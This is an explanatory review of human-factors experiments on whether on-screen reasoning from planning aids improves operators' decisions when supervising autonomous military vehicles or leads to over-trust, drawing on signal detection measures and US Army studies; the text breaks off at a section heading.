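# Real-time AI explanations for operators supervising autonomous drones: better decisions or over-trust?

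## What the operator decides, and how over-trust is measured

In supervised autonomy, which engineers also call human-on-the-loop control, a drone or ground robot plans or acts by itself while a person, the operator, monitors it and may intervene. One attraction is that a single operator can look after several vehicles. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sets this out as an aim for future unmanned systems. The operator then no longer works out each plan but judges the software's plans, often within seconds.

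For more than a decade, researchers have tried to make that judgement easier by showing operators explanations, meaning on-screen information during the mission about why the software recommends or does something. They hope that operators who see the reasons will accept good plans and catch bad ones, but the reasons may also make a bad plan look better than it is, leading the operator to let it through. Both effects can occur in the same experiment, so it matters what the experimenters measure.

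### A mission from the operator's seat

Suppose an operator is guarding a base with a few drones, boats and ground robots when a report comes in of a suspicious truck on the access road. The operator asks for a close look. The planning software (the "aid") proposes sending drone 4, although drone 2 is closer, and shows the route as a dashed line on the map.

Without an explanation, the operator can accept the proposal or open menus to compare the two drones' sensors and fuel. An explanation shows this comparison on the screen. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle could arrive, and fainter the worse its equipment suits the task. Drone 2 appears large but faint because it is near but lacks the right camera. Coloured blocks can also show how much fuel the plan would burn, with a red line at the level where the vehicle has to refuel.

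An operator accepts the aid's plan by confirming it or, if the aid acts unless stopped, by doing nothing. Overriding the plan means replacing it with another. Chen and colleagues count both confirming and not intervening as acceptance. This is reasonable, but not intervening is a weaker sign of agreement because the operator may have been busy with another vehicle.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments in which people responded to proposals, supervised vehicles as they worked, or only monitored them. Someone who only monitors makes no decision that an experimenter could mark right or wrong, so the clearest evidence on overriding comes from tasks with distinct proposals. Even in those tasks, an operator with six vehicles to choose from may reject a wrong choice and replace it with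 another, which Chen and colleagues classify separately as plain error. Tasks with only two options avoid this problem, because rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one.

### Explanations, status displays and confidence figures

Much of what an operator sees is status information about the vehicle, namely its fuel, speed, altitude, position and radio link. An operator can read all of it and still not know why the aid recommends drone 4.

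A confidence figure ("80% sure") indicates only how likely the advice is to be right. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, treat confidence as separate from transparency because it expresses the automation's statistical uncertainty and gives no insight into its inner workings. The aid in their experiment used the labels "highly" and "somewhat" confident, which participants learned in training meant 90% and 60%.

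An operator who sees that the aid's confidence is 60% knows to be careful but not where to look. If the display also shows that the aid's six-minute arrival estimate for drone 4 assumes no headwind, while the weather panel reports a strong one, the operator can spot the mistake. So a confidence figure mostly changes how willing the operator is to accept the aid's plan on a given mission, whereas an explanation could also help the operator tell good plans from bad ones. It can only do so if the operator reads it and compares it with something else on the screen.

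### The three levels of the SAT model

Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed took their displays from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in the 2014 report. "Agent" is their word for the aid. The model borrows from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divided situation awareness into perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Chen and colleagues asked what a display would have to show about the aid to support each of these, and arrived at three levels:

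- **Level 1, goals and actions.** The aid's current state, its goals and intentions, and what it proposes to do. For the truck on the access road, this is the purpose of the flight, the choice of drone 4 and the dashed line.
- **Level 2, reasoning.** Why the aid proposes it, including the constraints it took into account: no-fly zones, terrain, sensors, fuel, the trade-offs against other vehicles.
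- **Level 3, projected outcomes.** What the aid expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed or fail, and how uncertain these projections are.

Researchers use "transparency level" to mean how much of this a display shows. The levels do not exactly match the distinctions above, because only Level 2 is entirely about reasons. Level 1 includes ordinary status information, so a "Level 1 display" may contain no reasons at all. Level 3 includes the probability of success, which is close to a confidence figure.

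Chen and colleagues did not think a display always needs all three levels. When time is short, they suggested, an operator might decide well enough from the proposed action and the projected outcome. Experimenters have tended to add the levels cumulatively, showing goals first, then goals with reasoning, then both with projections. An experiment that compares only Level 1 with all three levels can show that the added information matters, but it can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the projections. Van de Merwe and colleagues also cite an earlier review which found that researchers disagreed about which information belongs to which level, so two "Level 2" displays may have little in common.

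The model is known as a design checklist, but it also predicts that a transparent display will lead operators to accept the aid's advice more often when it is right and override it more often when it is wrong. Trust will not necessarily rise, because an operator who learns more about an unreliable aid should trust it less. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise because operators have more to read, with some relief where the software does calculations they would otherwise do themselves.

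### Automation bias and over-trust

People sometimes rely on automation when it is wrong, which researchers call misuse, or reject it when it would help, which they call disuse. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review of the subject, gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A drone operator can make the same two errors by accepting a bad plan or rejecting a good one.

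Lee and See define over-trust as an attitude, trust that exceeds what the system can do. Chen and colleagues define it as behaviour, counting every case in which the operator accepts the aid's advice when it is wrong. The behavioural definition is the useful one for judging a display, but it needs refining because almost any operator, however careful, will accept some bad plans that look good. Over-trust should therefore mean relying on the aid more than its accuracy warrants, and that warranted level of reliance has to be calculated.

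Automation bias, which means accepting an automated output instead of checking the available evidence, is the habit most likely to produce over-trust. It leads to errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because the aid raised no alert, and errors of commission, where the operator follows advice that other evidence contradicts. Complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated task, is closely related. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they normally do for someone supervising several drones. Complacency affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

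*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical article, distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the aid without checking contrary evidence that is readily available. In the strong form, the person knows of that evidence and follows the aid anyway. An explanation might help with the weak form because it shows the operator evidence. It's less clear how it would help an operator who has already seen a headwind that counts against the plan and still accepts the plan.

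An operator who accepts a bad plan may have skipped the check, or may have checked carefully and missed the error. The decision is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a record of where the operator looked.

### Why trust ratings are not enough

Self-reported trust is the easiest kind to measure. Tatasciore and colleagues, for instance, had participants rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A questionnaire is a sensible way to measure that attitude, but it is a poor way to detect over-trust.

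Lee and See treat trust as something that guides reliance without fully determining it. Workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in their own ability also affect reliance. An operator may distrust the aid and still accept its plan because there is no time to make another.

A trust rating also can't show over-trust by itself, because whether 4 out of 5 is too high depends on the aid's accuracy. If a display gives people good reasons to trust a good aid, a higher rating is desirable. A rating given at the end of a session is also an average, so it can miss someone whose overall trust is reasonable but who accepts the aid's advice on exactly the missions where it is wrong. Lee and See would call this a problem of resolution, meaning how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what the system can do.

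In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, average trust among participants who saw no confidence labels rose from 2.29 to 2.58 with the fuller explanation, but the share of wrong recommendations they overrode barely changed, from 72% to 73%. The trust scores alone are equally consistent with growing over-trust and deserved trust, so researchers must count participants' decisions to tell which occurred.

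### Hit rate, correct rejection rate, sensitivity and bias

Measuring over-trust starts with two rates. The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator overrides, and it is the most direct measure of override accuracy. The remaining cases are misses (rejecting a correct recommendation) and false alarms (accepting a wrong one). The false alarm rate is one minus the correct rejection rate. These terms come from signal detection theory, and the "signal" in the drone task is a correct recommendation.

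Neither rate means much without the other, because an operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate and a correct rejection rate of zero. Signal detection theory offers a way to tell whether a display helps operators distinguish good advice from bad or only makes them more willing to accept advice.

The theory pictures the operator as forming an impression, on each mission, of how good the proposal looks. Good proposals look better on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The operator accepts whenever the impression passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold lets in more good proposals and more bad ones. Raising the hit rate while also cutting false alarms requires the two sets to overlap less. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the usual formulas:

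d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 85% becomes about 1.04 and 30% becomes about −0.52. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average good proposal and the average bad one as they appear to the operator. A d′ of zero means the operator can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Agreement bias, c, is the position of the operator's threshold for accepting a proposal. It is zero when the operator favours neither accepting nor rejecting, and becomes more negative as the operator leans towards accepting.

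These measures rest on assumptions. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is free of bias only if both sets of impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread. Simple accept-or-reject data cannot show whether this is true, and they consider the equal spread especially doubtful. If the spreads differ, a shift in willingness to accept can show up as a change in d′. Having few wrong recommendations also makes the results imprecise. With 25, a single decision moves the correct rejection rate by four percentage points; with five, by twenty. In vehicle supervision, these measures appear mainly in experiments with the Recommender, an aid that picks one of two vehicles. Many other experiments report one or both rates without calculating the measures.

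### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an aid is right on 75 out of 100 missions. Without explanations, the operator accepts 85% of the good proposals and overrides 70% of the bad ones. Explanations raise the first rate to 95% and lower the second to 60%. The counts calculated from these rates are averages over many sets of 100 missions, so some are fractions.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
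|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted (of 75) | 63.75 | 71.25 |
| Good proposals rejected | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| Bad proposals overridden (of 25) | 17.5 | 15 |
| Bad proposals accepted | 7.5 | 10 |
| Total accuracy | 81.25% | 86.25% |
| d′ | 1.56 | 1.90 |
| c | −0.26 | −0.70 |

For the display without explanations, d′ is 1.04 − (−0.52) = 1.56 and c is −½ (1.04 − 0.52) = −0.26. With explanations, the z values are about 1.64 and −0.25, so d′ is 1.90 and c is −0.70.

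Total accuracy and d′ both improve, but the operator also accepts a third more bad proposals, 10 instead of 7.5. Reporting only total accuracy or only d′ would miss this. The explanations made good and bad proposals easier to tell apart, but the threshold for accepting a proposal also fell, which more than cancelled the gain on the bad ones. Had the explanations raised d′ to 1.90 and left c at −0.26, the operator would have accepted about 89% of the good proposals and overridden about 76% of the bad ones, an improvement on both counts.

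Whether explanations are worth adding depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If rejecting a good plan does 1 unit of harm and accepting a bad one does k units, the total harm per 100 missions is 11.25 + 7.5k without explanations and 3.75 + 10k with them. Explanations prevent 7.5 needless rejections but add 2.5 bad acceptances, so the two displays break even at k = 3. If both mistakes are equally harmful, explanations reduce the total from 18.75 to 13.75. At k = 5, they raise it from 48.75 to 53.75. When the operator is choosing which of two drones should photograph a road, either mistake may lose a few minutes. Accepting a route over an air-defence battery can lose the aircraft, so k can easily exceed 3 in that case.

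The same reasoning explains why a negative c is not in itself a fault. *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) shows that the best threshold depends on how common each kind of case is and on the consequences of each error, so the most accurate threshold can be the worse choice. In one of the paper's simulations, a correct decision earned 10 points, a false alarm lost 15 and a miss lost only 1. The threshold with the highest accuracy, 84%, earned 7.1 points per decision, while a more cautious one with 82% accuracy earned 7.5.

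In the invented example, good proposals outnumber bad ones three to one, so some leaning towards acceptance is justified as long as a bad acceptance does less than three times as much harm as a needless rejection. If the two errors are equally harmful and d′ is 1.90, the best value of c is about −0.58, so the operator at −0.70 is only slightly too ready to agree. If a bad acceptance does five times as much harm, the best value is about +0.27, which leans towards rejection, and the same behaviour is badly over-trusting. Few experiments state how much harm a wrong acceptance would do in the field, so the pair of raw rates is more useful to a reader than any single score.

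### Workload and situation awareness

Experimenters also measure how much effort an explanation requires of the operator. They usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Because people fill it in after a block of missions, it can obscure brief peaks in workload. Tatasciore and colleagues instead asked for a single rating from 1 to 10 after every mission, with five seconds to answer. Some researchers add a physical measure such as pupil diameter, and many record how long decisions take.

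Workload may fall and decisions may get faster because the explanation made checking easier, or because the operator stopped checking. Either change is a good sign if the correct rejection rate does not drop, and a warning sign if it does.

Researchers commonly measure situation awareness by freezing the simulation, blanking the screen and asking operators where the vehicles are, what a threat means for the plan and what will happen next. The score is the share of correct answers. These questions can be about the world or the aid, and the difference matters because Chen and colleagues designed their levels around understanding the aid's task, logic and predictions. If the display shows the aid's reasons and researchers then ask for those reasons, a higher score shows that operators read the display, but they may still have missed events such as a truck turning off the road.

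### The comparison condition

Experiments measure the effect of an explanation against a baseline, and the baseline varies. The cleanest is an explanation-free baseline, with the same aid and task but no reasons shown. Many experiments use a low-transparency baseline, in which the comparison group already sees part of the reasoning. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the low-transparency screen had a table with taller rows for the vehicle capabilities that the aid weighted more heavily. The table already gave a small part of the explanation, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more.

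The two baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same display. Suppose a little reasoning makes operators more likely to agree with the AI, and further detail changes nothing. Comparing low with high transparency would then show no effect on correct rejections, and a designer might conclude that explanations are harmless. Comparing either level with no explanation would show fewer correct rejections. A little reasoning could also bring most of the benefit, in which case comparing low with high transparency would understate it.

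Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed only studies that compared degrees of transparency. They concluded that transparency shows promise for situation awareness and performance without added workload, at least where people respond to proposals or supervise. This conclusion rests on comparisons of more transparency with less, and some of the experiments may have shown reasons on the screen in every condition.

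Comparing operators who get recommendations with reasons to operators who work unaided raises a different problem, because any difference mixes the effect of the reasons with the effect of being told what to do. Even the usual designs don't fully solve this problem. *Deciphering automation transparency*, another experiment on choosing between vehicles, notes that earlier work had coupled the extra information with a recommendation, which may itself encourage automation bias. The experimenters therefore separated the two, so that people could use the information to reach their own decision.

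## Defending a base with several unmanned vehicles: the US Army planning-agent experiments

In two simulation experiments involving the US Army Research Laboratory, operators chose between two plans. The first experiment included a display that showed no reasons for the plans. Both experiments came out of IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), a programme that the US Department of Defense funded to study how one person could defend a coastal base with unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. "UxV" means an unmanned vehicle of any type.

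Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe how the full system is meant to work. It starts from a "play", a template for a type of mission. The software picks the vehicles and sensors, plans the routes and monitors progress, while the operator can adjust the plan or choose another. The experiments used a simplified interface and a simulated planner, so the researchers could decide in advance when the planner would be wrong.

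### The task

Each participant managed six vehicles, two of each type. Before a mission, they watched the vehicles' positions and status and received four messages, such as patrol reports, vehicle updates and notes from the commander. Only two mattered for the task. A simulated commander then gave an order, for example to respond to an unknown craft near the shore. The aid recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. The participant had to choose between the plans by weighing the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each.

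Plan A was right on five of the eight missions. On the other three, plan B was right because of information that the participant had but the aid did not, such as a change in what the commander wanted or new intelligence.

### From a bare plan to reasons and uncertainty

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, ran the first experiment with three displays based on the SAT model. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department's research organisation, describes what was on them:

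- **Basic plan.** A short statement of the proposal, such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat", with no reason for preferring it.
- **Added reasoning.** A text box listed the factors behind the recommendation, including speed, coverage, vehicle capabilities and the environment. A wheel-shaped graphic (a "sprocket") showed the same factors as wedges of different sizes and colours.
- **Added projections with uncertainty.** Where the aid was unsure about a factor, its wedge and the vehicle's icon became transparent, and a line of text explained the doubt, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

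The participants were college students. Each completed eight missions on each of the three displays, and each set of eight included three wrong recommendations. This within-subjects design compares people with themselves, so differences in ability between participants do not distort the results. The researchers also varied which missions went with which display, so that no display always got the easier missions.

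Bhaskara reports the two rates for the fuller displays and the gain from adding reasoning, which together imply the rates for the basic plan. The last three columns of the table apply the previous section's formulas to those rates. They are approximate because they use group averages rather than each participant's own score.

| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Total accuracy | d′ | c |
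|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Added reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Added projections with uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

With the basic plan, participants scored only slightly above the 62.5% they would have got by accepting every recommendation. Adding reasons raised the hit rate and the correct rejection rate by similar amounts and barely changed the agreement bias. Adding uncertainty then raised the correct rejection rate by another 14 points, with almost no change in the hit rate. This is close to what the SAT model's designers had hoped for.

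The results also suggest that there was little over-trust for the explanations to correct. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best c for an aid that is right five times in eight is about −0.61 with the basic plan, −0.33 with reasons and −0.24 with uncertainty. Participants were less ready to agree than they should have been with the basic plan, and close to the best c with the other two. They accepted 45% of the bad plans on the basic display mainly because they could not tell them from the good ones. Over-trust would be a greater concern if sending the wrong boat did much more harm than rejecting the right one.

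### Time, workload and trust in the first experiment

Mercado and colleagues found that response time did not increase as they added information. Workload did not rise either, on the NASA-TLX or on the eye-tracking measures that van de Merwe and colleagues also list in their review. These were the more surprising findings, because earlier research had led the experimenters to expect that more information would improve decisions but make the work slower and more tiring.

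The questionnaire measured trust in the aid's different functions separately, and the researchers analysed two of them. Trust in how the aid analysed information was about the same with every display. Bhaskara reports that the researchers had expected this because the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Trust in the aid's suggestions and decisions was higher with the fullest display than with the basic plan, and trust with the middle display did not differ reliably from either.

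Operators overrode the most bad plans with the fullest display, which suggests that their higher trust in the aid was not over-trust, even though the aid was no more accurate with that display. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the Army work, offers one possible explanation, that people come to trust an unreliable aid's ability to recognise its own limits. Operators could have that kind of trust and still reject particular plans, but the questionnaire did not measure it directly.

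### The follow-up

The third display in the first experiment combined projections with uncertainty, so nobody could tell which had helped. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) returned to the base-defence task with a revised interface in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. They moved most of the explanation from the map to a separate area below it, which used text and sliding bars.

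According to Bhaskara, even the sparsest display in this experiment included reasoning: it showed how heavily the aid weighted time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, with statements such as "Hawk is the fastest UAV". The second display added projections, such as that Hawk would arrive first. The third added uncertainties and how the aid had handled them. In one example, the time needed to search for a man was unknown, and the aid assumed he would be found quickly.

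Published descriptions of this design conflict. In the abstract of their 2020 article, Stowers and colleagues list the three displays as basic information, then reasoning, then uncertainty, which is nearly the same as in the first experiment. Bhaskara, the 2018 review, and Barnes and colleagues all describe reasoning in every condition, with projection and uncertainty added one at a time. If they are right, the follow-up had no condition without explanations, so it can only show whether more information helps operators who already see the agent's reasoning.

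Participants made the most correct decisions with the fullest display, both in accepting good plans and in rejecting bad ones. Barnes and colleagues report that the improvement was clearest for correct rejections, as it had been when Mercado and colleagues added uncertainty information. It is less clear whether this information contributed much beyond the projections. Bhaskara points out that the early report of the experiment gave no statistical test of the differences in hit rate between the displays.

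### Where the two experiments differ

Neither experiment found a significant rise in workload, despite their different interfaces, but their results for response time conflict. Participants in the follow-up took longer to decide when the display held more information, a delay that Stowers and colleagues describe as small and attribute to the extra reading. The change of layout may explain the conflict, since a wedge or a faded icon on the map takes less time to read than a sentence below it. This is a guess, because neither experiment compared the two layouts. The follow-up may also have begun from a fuller display, in which case the two experiments measured how adding different information affected response time.

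Participants decided more slowly but more accurately, probably because they were reading the explanations and using them. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the mission. An operator watching an unidentified boat several miles offshore has time to read another sentence, but one whose vehicles are under fire may not. Bhaskara recommended testing whether the benefits hold under time pressure and additional work, which these two experiments did not vary.

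Barnes and colleagues report that adding uncertainty information to the display significantly improved scores on the trust scales in the first experiment but not in the follow-up. According to the 2018 review, one kind of trust, in the aid's ability to analyse information, did rise with fuller displays. Participants made their best decisions with the display that included uncertainty, but gave it the lowest usability score of the three. A designer who relied on operators' preferences would probably not have chosen the display that led to the best decisions.

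### Why uncertainty might help

Unlike a confidence figure, a note about fog and speed shows which part of the plan might fail. If the aid also states its assumption, the operator can consider whether that assumption is reasonable.

Bhaskara suggests that the uncertainty information encouraged participants to question the recommendation and eventually reject it. This fits the results of the first experiment, but it doesn't explain how the information helped. The bad plans were bad because the aid had missed a message from the commander or an intelligence report, and a note about fog does not obviously help anyone notice that. Any sign of doubt may have made participants go back to the messages. Alternatively, faded icons may have appeared more often beside bad plans, in which case participants could have learned to treat them as a warning without following the reasoning. The acceptance and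 rejection rates are consistent with both explanations.

Showing uncertainty helped less in another project under the same Defense Department initiative. Its participants monitored the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. They understood the robot's reasoning and anticipated its next state better when the display showed its predictions as well as its reasons, but adding uncertainty did not help further. They did not have to accept or reject a plan, so they had no decision in which to use the information about uncertainty. The contrast suggests that uncertainty is worth showing when it is relevant to a choice the operator has to make, though the two projects differed in many other ways.

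### How far the favourable result carries over

In the first experiment, explanations appeared to improve override accuracy by a wide margin with no downside, but three features of the design limit what we can conclude from this result.

The IMPACT aid was right only 62.5% of the time, which is unusually low. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a threshold of about 70% reliability, above which people become more likely to rely on automation, and they set their own aid at 75%. Participants using the IMPACT aid met three bad plans in every block, so they had good reason to keep checking. Complacency is most worrying in a different situation, when an operator's aid has been right, say, forty times in a row.

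The size of the benefit would change too, even if the rates stayed the same. Going from the basic plan to the fullest display raised the correct rejection rate by 26 points. With 37.5 bad plans per 100 missions, operators would catch almost ten more of them, but with an aid that is right 95% of the time, they would catch only 1.3 more. Most of the gain would then come from accepting good plans, about 12 more per 100 missions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations help people who are already checking a mediocre aid, but weak evidence that explanations would keep people alert to the rare mistakes of a very good one.

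The aid's errors were also of a kind that explanations could help operators catch. Its facts were accurate and its reasoning was sound as far as it went, but it lacked information that the operator had. For example, a message might report that the commander now cares more about speed than coverage, while the explanation shows that the aid chose plan A for its coverage. An operator who reads both can see the conflict, whereas one who gets only the basic plan has to work out what plan A is good at.

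Real operators will often know things their software doesn't, so this case is realistic and worth designing for. But software also makes mistakes, such as misreading a sensor or using an old map. The explanation would then repeat the mistake and might make a bad plan look well supported. These experiments did not include explanations with false information, so their correct rejection rates should not be applied to faults of that kind, which an operator may have no independent way to spot.

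Finally, the basic plan display was a very sparse baseline. Participants had to judge the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and the reasoning display showed them exactly those factors. Some of the improvement may have come from having the relevant facts in one place rather than from learning why the aid preferred plan A. A plain table comparing the two plans, without the aid's reasons, might have done as well. This hardly matters to a designer who only wants better decisions, but it does affect the claim that operators benefit from understanding the aid's reasoning.

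Testing that claim would require a fourth display that gave the same facts without explaining how the aid used them. *Deciphering automation transparency* takes a different approach, using a later vehicle-selection task in which participants saw different amounts of information with or without a recommendation. Additional information improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation. If the facts alone were enough to improve decisions, they should have helped without a recommendation too.

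## Rerouting a robot convoy: when more reasoning brought complacency

In the base-defence experiments, the explanations also put the facts an operator needed in one place, so it was hard to tell how much the reasons themselves helped. Two convoy experiments from the US Army Research Laboratory better isolate the effect of the reasons. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), every participant had enough information to judge the aid's proposals without an explanation, and the researchers varied how much reasoning the aid's messages contained. In the first experiment, participants accepted far fewer wrong proposals when the aid gave a short reason. When the aid also gave the age of the information behind that reason, most of the improvement disappeared.

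### The convoy task

In a simulation, the participant rides in a manned vehicle along a planned route through a town, accompanied by a drone and a ground robot. Icons on a map mark possible dangers, such as a roadside bomb, a sniper or dense fog. Text messages from a command post confirm a danger or report that it has cleared. As the convoy nears each danger, the aid, RoboLeader, proposes a detour, and the participant either accepts it or keeps to the planned route.

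RoboLeader made six proposals in each of three half-hour missions. Four were right, and two were wrong because of something command had reported. Participants also watched camera feeds, clicked on any hostile person they saw, answered questions from command, and ignored messages addressed to other units. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge each proposal, but the simulation then paused until they chose a route. The experiments therefore tested people whose attention was divided but who could take their time over each decision.

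Each experiment had 60 participants, recruited through a university and about 21 years old on average, in three groups of 20. The first group saw only a notice that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. The second also saw the reason, for example "due to Potential IED" (a possible homemade bomb). The third saw the reason and a report time, such as "TOR: 1 [hr]", which meant that RoboLeader had received the information an hour earlier. Wright and colleagues included the report time to encourage participants to evaluate the information instead of simply responding. But they predicted that the extra information would overload the third group, which would therefore accept more wrong proposals than the second.

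### Experiment 1: information about one route

In the first experiment, the map showed dangers only on the planned route. The researchers told participants nothing about the detour except that it was at least as safe. The table shows group averages. The two rates, d′, and c were calculated from the average error counts, so they are approximate.

| | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and report time |
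|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Good proposals rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct rejection rate | 46% | 81% | 56% |
| Hit rate | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| d′ | 1.36 | 2.21 | 1.68 |
| c | −0.79 | −0.23 | −0.69 |
| Seconds per correct rejection | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Seconds per wrong acceptance | 8.0 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 |
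| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Targets found | 44.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 |

When proposals came without reasons, participants accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Only two of the 20 participants caught all six wrong proposals, and six participants accepted them all. With reasons, nine caught all six and nobody accepted them all, while the hit rate hardly changed.

This is a large effect for a few words that repeated what the map icon showed. As in the base-defence task, the reason probably helped operators notice when the aid had missed a message from command.

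As the researchers had predicted, people in the third group accepted significantly more wrong proposals than those who saw the reasons alone, averaging 2.65. That was still 0.6 fewer than in the group without reasons, but with only 20 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. The third group was also not clearly worse than the second in overall accuracy. Participants in the three groups averaged 14.1, 15.7 and 14.7 correct decisions out of 18, and the drop from 15.7 to 14.7 was not statistically significant.

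Whether this was over-trust depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. For an aid that is right two times in three, if both kinds were equally harmful, the best values of c for the three groups would be about −0.51, −0.31 and −0.41. By that standard the first and third groups were too ready to agree, and the second was about right. But a wrong acceptance only sent the convoy on a needless detour, along a road that participants believed to be at least as safe. If that did half as much harm as refusing a detour the convoy needed, the best c without reasons would be about −1.0, and even the first group would not count as over-trusting. Participants in that group clearly checked less well, but the experiment can't show that their habit was dangerous.

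The group that caught the most wrong proposals gave the lowest trust and usability ratings, significantly lower than those of the third group. In the first base-defence experiment, by contrast, trust in the aid's suggestions was highest with the most effective display. Wright and colleagues suggest that people who saw plain reasons became more critical of RoboLeader, which would explain both the lower ratings and the better decisions.

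Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, whether measured by questionnaire or by pupil size and gaze. Those who saw report times felt less time pressure and frustration than those who saw reasons alone. The groups found nearly the same number of targets, but people without reasons reported more false targets (20.8 on average, against 16.4 with reasons).

The situation awareness results are harder to interpret. People who saw report times did better on Command's questions about what the convoy had passed than people who saw only reasons. Scores on questions about how safe the current route would be rose gradually from group to group. Scores on questions about why the convoy was on that route, which concerned the route decision most directly, did not differ reliably. Wright and colleagues think the group that saw report times noticed more of its surroundings because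 it neglected the route. If so, it should probably also have found more targets in the same camera feeds, but it did not.

### Experiment 2: information about both routes

For the second experiment, with 60 new participants, the researchers also marked dangers on the detour. They lengthened the messages to list each danger with the weight RoboLeader had given it, such as high for a possible bomb, medium for a sniper and low for fog. The third group saw a report time beside each item.

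| | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and report time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Good proposals rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct rejection rate | 83% | 85% | 75% |
| Hit rate | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| d′ | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.32 |
| c | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.01 |
| Seconds per correct rejection | 10.8 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Seconds per wrong acceptance | 12.2 | 14.4 | 12.4 |
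| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Targets found | 45.3 | 47.7 | 40.3 |

As before, wrong acceptances fell slightly when reasons were given and rose when report times were added, but neither change was statistically significant. Trust, situation awareness and overall workload did not differ reliably either. Participants' pupils were smaller in the groups with reasons, which suggests that the explanations made the task a little easier. The third group found about seven fewer targets than the second, a borderline significant difference, so reading the longest messages may have taken attention away from the cameras.

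In the groups given no reasons, wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 in the experiment without the extra map icons to 1.00 in the one with them. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings reduces complacency. But needless rejections rose from 0.85 to 3.75. Sensitivity barely changed, while c moved from −0.79 to +0.24, so the icons mostly made people more reluctant to accept a detour, but not much better at telling good detours from bad ones. The researchers note that participants had one piece of information about the planned route and two about the detour, which gave them more grounds for refusing it, and they advise caution in comparing the experiments.

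This also changes how the third group's results look. Its members accepted 0.6 more wrong proposals than people who saw only reasons, but they also rejected 0.7 fewer good ones. The three groups averaged 13.2, 13.3 and 13.4 correct decisions out of 18. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best c here is about −0.5, so all three groups were too reluctant to agree, the third least so. A wrong acceptance may have been more serious than in the first experiment, because the detour now had its own dangers. If so, the third group's extra wrong acceptances would matter more. Even so, the error counts alone do not show that report times made anyone over-trust RoboLeader.

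An uneven split of participants may have hidden a benefit of the plain reasons. Before the missions, participants answered a questionnaire meant to measure how prone they were to complacency with automation. In both groups that saw reasons, high scorers caught fewer of the wrong proposals than low scorers did, while in the group without reasons the two did about equally well. By chance, 15 of the 20 people who saw plain reasons were high scorers, compared with eight in the group without reasons and nine in the other group that saw reasons. However, the subgroups are small, and the effect of the reasons did not vary significantly with questionnaire score.

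### Does a fast answer show complacency?

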